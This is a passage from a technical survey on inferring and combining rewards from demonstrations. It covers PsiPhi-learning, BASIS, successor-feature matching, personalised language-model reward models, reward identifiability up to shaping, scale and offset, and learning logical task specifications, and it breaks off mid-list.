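Filos and colleagues tested PsiPhi-learning in a motorway simulation where the agent observed the five nearest cars. When those cars had the same goal as the agent, behaviour cloning and SQIL learned fastest, though PsiPhi-learning was competitive. SQIL is an imitation method that gives a reward of 1 for demonstrated transitions and 0 for all others. When the other cars stood still and the agent had to accelerate and change lanes, both imitation methods did badly, while PsiPhi-learning did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. In the most realistic version, where drivers differed in their preferred speed, lane and following distance, PsiPhi-learning clearly beat every other method. Filos and colleagues ran most of their tests three times.

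To test the inferred rewards separately, the experimenters trained a new agent on them and measured its return on the true task. A score of 1 means that the agent's return equalled that of the same kind of agent trained on the true reward. GAIL, one of the comparison methods, trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's and uses the classifier's output as a reward.

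| Environment | Inverse temporal-difference learning | Behaviour cloning | SQIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout driving | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Coin-collecting grid | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| FruitBot, a video game | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The comparison methods received a label for the task each recording came from, while inverse temporal-difference learning received only a label for the agent that produced it. But the new agent also trained by acting in the environment, which behaviour cloning does not do, and this may explain part of its lead over cloning. GAIL also trains this way, and it scored lower than the new agent in all three environments, though the gap was large only in the roundabout. In FruitBot, where the agent's input is raw images, no method reached two-fifths of the attainable return.

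In another test, the shared features improved as the agent practised. The experimenters held back a fifth of the roundabout recordings and measured how accurately each method predicted the drivers' actions in them. Behaviour cloning and inverse temporal-difference learning on its own both reached slightly over 80%. The full method, which also refined φ on a series of new tasks, reached about 95%. It learned from the same recordings, so the gain came from better features.

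### The coin-world test of new combinations

The test closest to combining tasks took place on a 7 × 7 grid with coloured coins. The demonstrators collected either red or green coins. The learned features separated the colours fairly cleanly, with one feature most active at red coins, another at green and a third at yellow. The agent then faced four tasks that gave red and green each a positive or negative weight:

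| Task | PsiPhi-learning, no practice | PsiPhi-learning, 1 episode | SQIL, 0 or 1 episode | SQIL, 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green both positive | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Red positive, green negative | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Green positive, red negative | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Both negative | −0.4 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

Without practice, PsiPhi-learning got the full score only on the first task, which is weak evidence of zero-shot combination. It still did slightly better than SQIL, perhaps because it refits its task weights at every step of an episode. After one episode, it had enough reward data to fit the weights correctly, and it got the full score on every task.

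SQIL's initial scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1 match those of a single policy that always collects both colours. SQIL apparently had no input identifying the task, so it had to learn a new policy each time, while PsiPhi-learning only had to find a few task weights. The result supports keeping these weights separate from the rest of the agent, because this makes adaptation fast. But an imitation policy can also take a task description as input. A cloned policy with one input for red and another for green would have been a fairer baseline, and without one the experiment provides little evidence about whether policies combine less well than rewards.

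### Learning the features before seeing a demonstration

PsiPhi-learning learns both what matters in an environment and how much each demonstrator values it from the same recordings. *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) separates these problems. Its method, BASIS, first trains an agent by reinforcement learning on several tasks with known rewards. This produces shared features φ, a shared network for successor features, and a list of weights for each task.

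Given demonstrations of a new task, the agent starts from the average of the weights it has already learned. It holds φ fixed and adjusts the weights and successor features with the same two losses as PsiPhi-learning. If the new task resembles the old ones, most of the change should be in the weights, which are far fewer than a network's parameters.

In the main experiment, the agent learned to pick red, orange and green fruit as three separate tasks. A demonstrator then picked 80% red fruit, 20% orange and no green, a mixture the agent had never practised. Abdulhai and colleagues compared BASIS with IQ-Learn (an imitation method that learns action values), inverse Q-learning, and a version of BASIS that learned its features from demonstrations instead of known rewards. They ran each method with ten random seeds.

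BASIS predicted the demonstrator's reward better after 100 demonstrations than the other methods did after 1,000. Its behaviour improved more slowly than its reward predictions. After 10,000 demonstrations, its return was still 15 below the demonstrator's 40, although this was the smallest gap of any method. Behaviour probably lagged because predicting the reward requires only new weights, while acting well on the mixture requires new successor features.

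The paper reports similar results for driving. The demonstrator used a combination of speed, following distance and lane that did not occur in the training tasks. On the motorway, BASIS predicted the reward more accurately after one demonstration than any other method eventually did. It kept to the demonstrator's preferred left lane about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for IQ-Learn.

Removing either the earlier training or the successor features made the results worse in all three environments. Without the earlier training, the method still matched or beat the three comparison methods on fruit picking and the motorway but did badly on the roundabout. How much the earlier training helped therefore depended on how hard it was to find the relevant features from demonstrations alone.

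Abdulhai and colleagues describe the need for someone to choose the preparatory tasks as the method's main limitation. A demonstrator might care about something that none of those tasks rewarded, such as a smooth ride. Because φ stays fixed, the agent could then represent that preference only if the features happened to include it.

### Imitation that leaves no reward behind

Shared features can also support imitation without producing a reward that anyone could combine. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, train a policy to collect the same discounted total of each feature as the demonstrator. At each stage of training, the agent uses the weights

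w = ψ̄_E − ψ̄_π

where ψ̄_E and ψ̄_π are the average feature totals, from the start of an episode, of the demonstrator and of the agent's current policy. A feature that the agent collects too little of gets a positive weight, and one that it collects too much of gets a negative weight. The agent changes its policy to earn more under these weights, then recalculates them.

Suppose a demonstrator takes the middle route in the two-step example and collects (0.8, 0.8), while the agent chooses L or R at random and collects (0.5, 0.5) on average. The weights are then (0.3, 0.3). Under these weights, L and R each earn 0.3 and the middle route earns 0.48, so the agent shifts towards the middle route. Once it takes this route every time, the weights are (0, 0) and learning stops.

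If the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of the features, an agent that matches the feature totals gets the same total reward as the demonstrator, without having to learn what the reward was. Jain and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated control tasks, all single tasks rather than mixtures, with one demonstration for each. The demonstrations needed to record only states, not actions. The method's average normalised return was 16% higher than that of its competitors.

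Averaging two demonstrators' feature totals to combine their tasks does not give the same result as averaging the rewards. In the two-step example, a demonstrator who takes L collects (1, 0) and one who takes R collects (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and any policy that matches it earns 0.5 on the equal mixture. An agent that maximised the average of the two rewards would take the middle route and earn 0.8. Recovering the rewards matters here because neither demonstrator showed the middle route, which is best for the mixture.

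### Splitting a reward into recognition and guidance

*Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) also divides a reward into parts, but the parts are not features with adjustable weights. The agent has between two and 25 demonstrations of a new task and 200 demonstrations of each of several related tasks, and it can practise only the new task. The situation varies between attempts. For example, a robot might have to open a drawer with the table, the arm and distracting objects in new positions each time.

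The first part of the reward comes from a network that takes a demonstration, a state and an action, and estimates how likely the action is to belong to expert behaviour for the demonstrated task. Training uses actions from the same task as positive examples, and actions from other tasks or from the agent itself as negative ones. The related tasks help the network learn which differences between situations matter.

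This network gives little guidance once the agent has strayed far from anything in the demonstrations. The second part therefore estimates how many steps separate each state s from the states that experts visit. This distance, p(s), is 0 at demonstrated states. Training pushes it up everywhere else, but does not let it fall by more than a fixed amount ζ from one state to the next. The full reward is

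R(s, a, s′) = d(s, a) + λ(p(s) − p(s′))

where d is the output of the first network. With the values that Liu and Zhang chose, λ = 100 and ζ = 0.001, moving one step closer to expert states earns at most about 0.1, while d lies between 0 and 1. Apart from discounting, the second part is a potential-shaping term, so it should make learning easier without greatly changing which policy is best.

The method succeeded in an average of 81.2% of attempts across nine navigation and robot-arm tasks with five seeds each, 24.7 percentage points above the best comparison method for each task. It had the highest average on eight tasks and was slightly behind on the ninth, a maze. Using both parts of the reward worked better than using only one.

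A cloned policy that takes a demonstration as input had the highest overall success rate of the comparison methods, at 40.7%. GAIL had 35.9%, and an inverse reinforcement learning method trained on several tasks had 26.1%. Liu and Zhang conclude that, with so few demonstrations and so much variation, inferring a reliable reward is harder than learning a policy directly. Their own reward-learning method outperforms the cloned policy, but it also uses cloning for its initial policy and an additional training loss.

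Eight of the nine tests used new single tasks. The ninth recombined familiar elements: the agent had to stack a purple block on a blue one after seeing demonstrations of purple on green, black on blue, and green on white. With 25 demonstrations of the new pair, it succeeded in 61.6% of attempts, compared with 25.9% for the best alternative. This suggests that the related tasks helped, but the agent had seen the new combination demonstrated, so it did not have to construct it from the parts.

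The reward is also of no use for later combinations. The agent trains it together with the policy, so it makes sense only alongside that policy. Liu and Zhang note that it cannot be reused to train a new policy from scratch.

### Features shared by people who disagree

The same division between shared features and personal weights appears in work on language models. Developers commonly train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The standard formula for the probability that someone prefers response y to response y′, given the prompt x, is

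P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

This is the soft-optimal rule for a choice between two actions. The same reward function r is usually applied to everybody. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a model that always gives the more popular answer disappoints the same 49% every time. A model that gives each answer in proportion to its popularity disappoints everyone about half the time.

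The reward for person h is r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h, where φ gives features shared across people and w_h is that person's list of weights. A large network learns φ from many raters' comparisons, along with separate weights for each rater. For a new person, the network stays fixed and only w_h is fitted. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has no misleading local optima and needs little data.

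Barreto and colleagues also ask how a developer should spread a fixed number of comparisons among raters. With m raters who each make n comparisons, the difference between the model's average error in training and in the whole population is, for large m, at most about

√((2g/m) × (V_within/n + V_between))

where g depends on how certain the bound has to be. V_within is how much the error varies among one person's comparisons, and V_between is how much the average error varies from person to person. More comparisons from the same people reduce only the first. If the two are equal, 10,000 raters with one comparison each give a bound about seven times smaller than 100 raters with 100 each. The same reasoning would favour many demonstrators with a few demonstrations each over a few prolific ones, although the theorem covers only comparisons.

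For their main experiments, Barreto and colleagues simulated people. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length and the number of adverbs. Each simulated person either liked or disliked each property, so there were 8,192 possible people. The researchers did not give the model these properties, so it had to learn its own features from about 61,000 pairs of responses. They tested it on 500 simulated people who had provided no training data.

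With ten comparisons from a new person, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that person's other choices. Another reward model had learned from everyone's choices without distinguishing between people, and adjusting only its last layer was no better than not adapting it at all. Learning a single reward for everybody apparently discards the differences that personal weights would need. The 2024 language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given the ten comparisons in their prompts.

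These artificial people suit the method because each one's preferences really are a weighted sum of a few properties. In a second test, Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten existing reward models as the "people". They held out each model in turn and fitted its weights from 50 comparisons, using only pairs on which at least three of the models disagreed with the majority. The method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, a less decisive result than with the artificial people.

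To turn personal rewards into behaviour, Barreto and colleagues had two language models write 40 responses to each prompt and chose the one with the highest personal reward. They scored the choices using the known preferences of the 500 artificial people, without human judges. These choices scored higher than those of the shared reward model, and the advantage grew with the number of responses to choose from. This procedure avoids the main difficulty of the two-step example. The reward applies to a complete response, so the agent can list the candidates and compare them, as one can with five routes. It does not need successor features, but it can only choose a response that one of the models has already written. They suggest passing the fitted weights to a method that produces a policy for any weighted mixture, such as successor features with GPI, but did not test this.

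### Choosing what to ask

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same model and focus on how to fit it. They arrange the comparisons in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. If preferences depend on a few shared features, a short list of weights for each person and a short list of features for each pair should explain the whole table.

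Fitting both lists at once is unstable, because the effect of each weight depends on the feature it multiplies. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore start from a standard matrix factorisation of the table, then refine the result to make the observed choices as likely as possible. They also penalise large personal weights. Without the penalty, the weights could grow and the features shrink without changing the predictions.

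For a new person, the method chooses each question based on the earlier answers. If all the pairs so far differed mainly in length, the person's weight for length is well known but the weight for formality is not, so the next pair should differ in formality. The algorithm finds the direction in which the weights are most uncertain and has the language model write two responses that differ as much as possible in that direction.

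Between 10 and 20 questions are enough to estimate a person's weights. In tests where language models simulated users, the personalised reward model began to outperform a standard one after five answers. Real people preferred the method's responses to GPT-4o's default responses in 67% of comparisons. This shows that a few answers can help tailor responses to a person's preferences, but the win rate reflects both the inferred weights and the procedure that writes the responses.

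### What counted as a new combination

The studies differ in what they asked of the agent and in how it learned about the new task:

| Method | Evidence about the new task | Test |
|---|---|---|
| PsiPhi-learning | Rewards observed in practice | Unseen combinations of two coin colours |
| BASIS | Demonstrations of the new task | Unseen mixtures of fruit and of driving preferences |
| Successor feature matching | One demonstration of the task | Single tasks |
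| Split rewards | 2 to 25 demonstrations, with practice | Single tasks, one of which recombined block colours |
| Reward features | 10 to 50 comparisons | Unseen patterns of likes and dislikes, and held-out reward models |
| Reward factorization | 5 to 20 comparisons | New users |

In the tests of unseen combinations, the agent still received evidence about the combination itself. This is a reasonable way to learn what a new person wants, but it differs from the case where somebody has demonstrated A and B separately and now asks for both. There, the agent would have to add the inferred weights w_A and w_B and act on the result, without rewards or demonstrations for the mixture.

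PsiPhi-learning already includes the components needed for such a test. An experimenter could add the weight vectors inferred from the red-coin and green-coin collectors, or subtract one from the other, and observe what the agent does. Neither Filos and colleagues nor Abdulhai and colleagues report this experiment. The sum would be an equal mixture only if both vectors were on the same scale, and in PsiPhi-learning the magnitude of each vector also reflects how consistently that demonstrator acted.

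## What demonstrations leave undetermined in a reward

Many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations of a task. If the agent performs only that task, it can use any of them, because they all lead to the demonstrated behaviour. But when the agent combines the reward with another task's reward, the choice can affect its behaviour.

### How many rewards fit one policy

For soft-optimal demonstrators, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) give an exact answer in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose that an observer knows the demonstrator's policy π and temperature α, the discount factor and the dynamics. The observer can choose any number v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward then makes π soft-optimal with v as its value function:

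R(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The policy contains no information about v, so one number per state remains undetermined. The two-step example has six rewards to infer, one for each action. The action probabilities at each junction add up to 1, so the policy supplies only four independent numbers and leaves two undetermined, one for each junction.

Changing v adds a potential-shaping term to the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to this term if the reward depends only on the state and action. If the reward also depends on the next state, moving reward between an action's possible next states also leaves the policy unchanged, as long as the average reward for that action stays the same.

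If the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes every action optimal.

### Scale

Suppose an inference algorithm returns ten times the true reward for task A and the correct reward for task B. The best policy for A stays the same. With the true rewards, the plain sum of the two tasks' rewards is 1.6 for M then m and 1 for L. With A's reward multiplied by 10, the sum is 8.8 for M then m and 10 for L, so the agent takes L, which earns nothing on task B. Any factor above 4 has the same effect in this example.

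The scale of the reward cannot be recovered from soft-optimal choices, because they depend only on the action values divided by the temperature. Multiplying both the reward and the temperature by ten leaves the demonstrator's behavior unchanged. Cao et al. and Skalse et al. omit scale from their lists of ambiguities only because they assume the temperature is known.

PsiPhi-learning is not given the demonstrator's temperature, and the reward it infers is the true reward divided by that temperature. Suppose the temperature is 0.02 for A's demonstrator and 0.1 for B's. The inferred reward is then 50 times the true reward for A and 10 times for B. The sum of the inferred rewards is 50 for L and 48 for M then m, so the agent chooses L and neglects task B only because B's demonstrator was less consistent.

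Rescaling every weight vector to the same length does not solve this problem, because doubling a learned feature and halving its weight changes the vector's length without changing the reward.

Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* that the assumed temperature sets the size of the inferred reward differences, because a higher temperature requires larger differences to explain the same consistent choices. They therefore rescale the inferred rewards to fit a known range.

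Giving the rewards for tasks A and B the same range would fix the two-step example, but it assumes that the best outcome of A matters as much as the best outcome of B. Separate demonstrations cannot show whether this is true, because neither demonstrator had to give up some of A to get more of B. The request for a mixture therefore has to specify how much of A to give up for a given gain in B.

### Constant offset

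Adding 5 to A's total reward on every route changes each route's total in a weighted mixture by the same amount, so the agent still chooses the same route.

The offset does more harm when rewards are combined by maximum or minimum. For "A or B", L and R should both score 1. With the offset, L scores 6, the larger of 6 and 0, while R scores 5, the larger of 5 and 1. Every route now scores its reward on A plus 5, so "A or B" becomes "A". Under the minimum, "A and B" becomes "B", because A's total is at least 5 on every route and B's is at most 1. The agent then takes R instead of M then m.

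The offset here applies once per route. Adding 5 to every step instead would favour longer routes and change the behaviour for task A, so demonstrations could rule it out. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every step does not change the behaviour for A, so it is as hard to detect as the once-per-route offset.

### Potential shaping

Shaping generalises the offset by letting it vary from state to state. For any function Φ of the state, the shaped reward is

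R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms are −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁), then γ(−Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂)), and so on. When they are summed, everything except −Φ(s₀) cancels. Under any policy, the values of all actions in state s therefore fall by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking stays the same.

Weighted mixtures survive shaping. If the inferred rewards for A and B have potentials Φ_A and Φ_B, then

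bR′_A + (1 − b)R′_B = bR_A + (1 − b)R_B + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ = bΦ_A + (1 − b)Φ_B

If each learned reward equals the true reward plus a shaping term, then a mixture of the learned rewards equals the true mixture plus a shaping term, so both mixtures have the same best policies. The proof works for any number of tasks and for negative weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour express this geometrically. They treat all shaped versions of a reward as a single object and show that these objects form a vector space, so we can add and scale them like ordinary rewards.

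No such proof is possible for maximum and minimum. In the two-step example, take a potential of 2 at the second junction and 0 elsewhere, and apply it to task A. The reward for M rises by 2 and the rewards for l, r and m each fall by 2, so A's total on every route is unchanged. Combining this reward with B's at each step gives the following totals, with the correct ones in brackets:

| Route | Sum | Minimum | Maximum |
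|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) |
| R | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) |
| M, then l | 0.9 (0.9) | −1.1 (0) | 2 (0.9) |
| M, then r | 0.9 (0.9) | −2 (0) | 2.9 (0.9) |
| M, then m | 1.6 (1.6) | −1.2 (0.8) | 2.8 (0.8) |

The sum is correct on every route. For "A and B", the agent avoids the only route that satisfies both tasks. For "A or B", it goes to M and turns r, which is worth 0.9, although L and R are each worth 1. Taking the minimum or maximum of whole-route totals would avoid the error here, but not if the first junction also had a potential, which would create an offset.

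### A policy already contains a reward for mixtures

Setting v to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula gives the reward α log π(a|s). *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the logarithm of the policy in this way to represent all the rewards that fit. This log-policy reward is a shaped version of the true reward, so the proof above applies to it. At a temperature of 0.1, adding the log-policy rewards for tasks A and B in the two-step example gives about −1.08 for L and −0.48 for M then m, a gap of 0.6, exactly as with the true rewards.

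An accurately cloned policy therefore contains everything that a soft-optimal demonstrator reveals about weighted mixtures. The agent must still solve the summed task and needs the temperatures to get the weights right, but both are also true if it infers a reward by other means. Divergence correction relies on the same relation. This weakens the fourth premise of the case for rewards, that policies do not combine as well. Inferring a reward helps with weighted mixtures only if the inference method adds information, such as features that several tasks share.

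### Why shared features make values comparable

Written out, the guarantee that Filos and colleagues prove for PsiPhi-learning is that the learned features φ and weights w_k satisfy, for each demonstrator k,

φ(s, a) · w_k = R_k(s, a)/α + F_k(s) − γF_k(s′)

where F_k is some function of the state. Adding these equations shows that φ · (bw_A + (1 − b)w_B) is the true mixture, divided by α and with a shaping term. An agent can therefore mix the inferred weight vectors directly. The proof assumes that all demonstrators have the same temperature, which is why it misses the problem of unequal consistency. It also treats the loss that recovers the features as exactly zero. A soft-optimal demonstrator's next action varies, so the relation can hold only on average.

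The theorem guarantees that the features are correct, up to shaping, only for the demonstrated tasks and weighted sums of them. It does not guarantee that each feature is correct on its own, so it does not cover a task whose weights are not a combination of the demonstrators' weights.

Generalized policy improvement (GPI) compares values across policies, so it also needs those values to be on a common scale, which cloning alone cannot ensure. Adding any function of the state, F_k(s), to all of demonstrator k's action values leaves the predicted choices unchanged, and F_k can differ between demonstrators. Suppose the best action is worth 3 under A's policy and 5 under B's. If cloning happens to add 4 to all of A's values, the agent compares 7 with 5 and follows A's policy even though B's is better.

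Shared features prevent this. Suppose that each learned feature is a shaped version of the true one, and let Φ(s) now be the list of their potentials. The same cancellation as before shows that every policy's successor features change by the same amount:

ψ′^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) − Φ(s)

For a task with weights w, the value of every action under every stored policy therefore falls by w · Φ(s). GPI compares these values within a single state, so its choice stays the same. With separate features for each demonstrator, the reductions would be w · Φ_A(s) and w · Φ_B(s), and the difference between them could determine which policy the agent follows.

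### What the demonstrations never showed

An optimal demonstrator of task A always takes L and never reaches the second junction. The recordings show only that nothing after M is better than L. They are consistent with m earning 0.8 on each task, but also with m earning nothing. If m earns 0.8, the best route for the mixture is M then m, and if it earns nothing, the best route is L or R. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because B's demonstrator never reaches the second junction either.

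Soft-optimal demonstrators eventually try every action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows, for very general sets of states and actions, that their behavior determines the reward up to shaping, except on transitions that never occur. But some actions can take a long time to appear. At a temperature of 0.1, A's demonstrator takes M then m in about one episode in 11, but at 0.02 it does so in only about one in 22,000. Demonstrators that are better at their own tasks therefore reveal less about the compromise.

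Features that always change together cause a similar problem. Suppose a driver is recorded only in traffic where the left lane is the fast one. The driver may like speed, the left lane or both, and weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) on speed and left lane can fit the recordings equally well. If the agent then combines this task with one that requires the right lane, the three sets of weights may lead to different driving.

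Vuorio and colleagues fill such gaps with a prior, an assumption about the reward made before seeing any data. In one of their examples, one door hides treasure with a reward of 10 and another hides a tiger with a reward of −100. The expert knows which door is which, so it never listens for the tiger, which has a reward of −1. An imitator without that knowledge picks a door at random and averages −45, ignoring discounting. An agent with a prior for the reward of listening can work out that it should listen first, and gets a total of 9 if listening always reveals the tiger. The designer has to supply this prior, and the demonstrations cannot correct it because the expert never listens in them.

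Learning the features beforehand from rewarded tasks, as Abdulhai and colleagues do, can also fill gaps, but it requires a simulator.

### How errors add up in a mixture

Rewards inferred from limited data are only approximately right, even after allowing for shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define the distance between two rewards as the smallest distance that shaping can achieve. If the inferred rewards for A and B are each within δ of the truth, any mixture of them with nonnegative weights that add up to 1 is also within δ of the true mixture. A policy optimized for the inferred mixture then loses at most δ²/(2η) under their bound, where η depends on the entropy bonus and the environment. Mixing with such weights in a fixed environment therefore does not amplify errors, provided the rewards are on the right scale.

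Ensuring that δ is small is harder, because a reward that makes the demonstrators look nearly optimal can still be far from the true one. For the usual entropy bonus, the constant in the paper's transfer bound that links the demonstrators' apparent suboptimality to the error in the reward contains the factor exp(2R_max/((1 − γ)α)), where R_max is the largest possible reward. With R_max = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is about 500 million, and it grows as the demonstrator becomes more consistent. The bound is for the worst case, and the paper leaves open how far it can be improved.

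### Several demonstrators of the same task

Cao and colleagues prove that observing two demonstrators with the same reward can determine that reward up to a constant if they have different discount factors or sufficiently different dynamics. The formula above must give the same reward for both, which yields one equation for each state and action. With n states, the unknowns are the 2n values of v, n for each demonstrator.

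In the two-step example, suppose one demonstrator of task A has a discount factor of 1 and another has 0.5. The shaping in the table adds 2 to M and subtracts 2 at the next step. These cancel for the demonstrator who does not discount. The later loss counts as only 1 for the other, so M would look better by 1 and that demonstrator would choose it more often. The second demonstrator's recordings therefore rule this shaping out. They do not rule out adding 5 to L, R and M, because both demonstrators would collect the extra 5 immediately on any route.

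This remedy is not very well suited to combining rewards. Weighted mixtures tolerate shaping, so they don't need it. Maximum and minimum do, but the remedy still leaves a constant undetermined, which is enough to turn "A or B" into "A". If the temperatures are unknown, it also leaves the scale undetermined, because multiplying the reward and all the temperatures by the same factor doesn't change any demonstrator's behaviour. It also requires at least two demonstrators for each task.

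*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into a practical test. Two demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant if and only if 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. In a grid with 100 states, two demonstrators were enough when their movements were random 20% and 40% of the time, respectively, or when they had different discount factors.

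The test can never succeed if the state includes something that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather. An agent cannot influence how often the sun shines, so its behaviour cannot show whether it likes sunshine. Every policy gets the same reward for sunshine, so in a weighted mixture that reward doesn't affect which policy is best. But if the mixture takes the maximum or minimum of the tasks' rewards, the reward for sunshine could determine which task's reward counts on a given day.

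Two environments can also pass the test and still be too similar in practice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case where actions have no effect in one environment and almost none in the other. A reward with the wrong sign then explains both demonstrators nearly perfectly, but an agent that used it where actions matter would do very badly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle that measures how different the two environments' shaping terms are. Villin and colleagues use the same angles to design sets of environments for their experiments. The number of demonstrations that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm needs from each expert grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

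### Known features and anchor outcomes

Knowing the true features can remove the offset as well. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes at random. With 400 states, demonstrations from two demonstrators supplied only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed. When they required the reward to be a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), the same demonstrations determined it exactly.

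In the two-step example, one demonstrator is enough if the observer knows the features and the temperature. An offset would have to add the same amount to L, which has features (1, 0), and to l, which has features (0.9, 0), and no change in the weights can do that. The right features have to come from a source other than the demonstrations, though, because features learned from the demonstrations may contain shaping.

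Another remedy is to specify the rewards of a few outcomes directly. If an observer knows that R and r earn nothing in task A, the choice frequencies and the temperature determine the other rewards. If the temperature is also unknown, one more known reward, such as 1 for L, sets the scale. In general, removing all the shaping requires knowing the reward of one action in every state, which is hard to do in a large environment.

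The Boolean task algebra needs fewer anchors because its tasks share a known penalty for each step. If the agent can move back and forth between neighbouring states, this penalty fixes the scale and removes all shaping except one constant added to every goal's reward. One goal with a known reward then fixes that constant.

Statistical conventions are easier to apply but less reliable. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two normalisations, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, that select a single reward from all those that fit the demonstrations. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes that the true reward is sparse (mostly zero) or has some other simple structure. A convention selects a unique reward, but a reward of zero means the same thing in tasks A and B only if the assumption behind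 the convention is true of both.

Comparisons can also provide anchors. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between short pieces of behaviour determine the reward of every possible transition, leaving no shaping or offset undetermined, if the noise follows the soft-optimal rule with a known temperature. This works because some of the comparisons are between a single step and doing nothing, which earns zero by definition. People may find such comparisons hard to make. Comparisons of complete episodes are more natural, but they leave some shaping undetermined, including the offset.

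### A few rewarded examples of the mixture

If the agent can observe rewards for the mixture itself, it can learn the relative scale from them. Over complete episodes from the same starting state, shaping changes each inferred total by a constant. The agent can therefore fit

total reward for the mixture = c_A × (inferred total for A) + c_B × (inferred total for B) + constant

If rewards in the two-step example are noise-free, the agent can determine all three unknowns by trying L, R, and M followed by m, once each. This corrects unequal temperatures, offsets and shaping, but not errors about outcomes absent from the demonstrations. For "A and B" or "A or B", the agent would have to fit a separate scale and offset for each task inside the minimum or maximum, which ordinary regression cannot do. It would also have to remove any shaping that varies between states before combining the rewards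 step by step.

PsiPhi-learning did something similar in the coin world. The drawback is that somebody must be able to score the mixture, and the agent must try the mixture before performing it well, so the combination is no longer zero-shot.

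## Learning logical task rules from demonstrations

Inferred rewards can combine badly under "and" and "or" because demonstrations do not determine their offset or shaping. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, avoid this problem by inferring a specification, a yes-or-no rule for whether a whole trajectory counts as success, instead of a numerical reward. They argue against learning numerical rewards if the learned tasks will later be combined.

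### The case against numerical rewards

Their example is a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. It must reach a charging tile without touching lava. If it steps in water, it must also visit a drying tile before it charges.

Like "coffee, then office", the drying requirement depends on past events, so a reward can express it only if the state records them. The relevant part of the history is unknown in advance, and storing the whole history makes the number of states grow exponentially with episode length.

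Adding a reward for charging to a reward for drying off is unreliable because the resulting behaviour depends on the relative scale of the two rewards and on the discount factor. Averaging soft-optimal values, as Haarnoja and colleagues do, limits the loss of reward, but the agent may still cross lava.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also show that a learned reward can fail after a small change in the environment. They removed the water and drying tiles and applied maximum-entropy IRL, which looks for a reward that explains the demonstrations while assuming as little else as possible about the demonstrator. The reward could depend on three yes-or-no features: whether the robot was on lava, on a charging tile, or wet. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent that maximised the learned reward avoided the lava and reached a charging tile. When they then removed only the top-left charging tile,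 the path with the highest discounted reward went through the lava, although a safe path was available.

Some invented numbers illustrate how this can happen. Suppose charging earns 10 and ends the episode, and stepping on lava costs 3.

| Path | Steps | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe path to the near charger | 3 | 3.29 |
| Path to the far charger, with lava on the second step | 4 | 0.84 |
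| Safe path to the far charger | 8 | 0.51 |

The agent goes to the near charger if it can. Without that charger, it crosses the lava, because discounting makes the long safe path almost worthless. A lava penalty above about 3.7 would prevent the crossing. But an optimal demonstrator takes the near charger whether the penalty is 3 or 30, so the demonstrations do not distinguish between these values.

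A numerical reward with a large enough penalty would have been safe, so the failure comes partly from missing evidence. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that summed rewards can go wrong, but they do not test a sum of two tasks, since their example concerns one task in a changed environment.

### How rules combine

A rule is equivalent to a reward of 1 for a successful trajectory and 0 for any other. The minimum, maximum and reflection from the Boolean task algebra then express "and", "or" and "not" over whole trajectories instead of goals. "If A, then B" is the maximum of "not A" and B.

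Every rule uses the same two values, 0 and 1, so there is no scale or offset to infer. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* that replacing these with almost any other two values would not change which rule best explains the demonstrations.

Rules can refer to the past with terms such as "always", "once" and "since". The drying rule becomes "always, if the robot is on a charging tile and was once in water, it has not been in water since it last visited a drying tile".

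### Inferring a rule

The method compares the demonstrators with an agent that acts at random:

1. List the candidate rules.
2. For each rule, find the share p of demonstrations that satisfy it.
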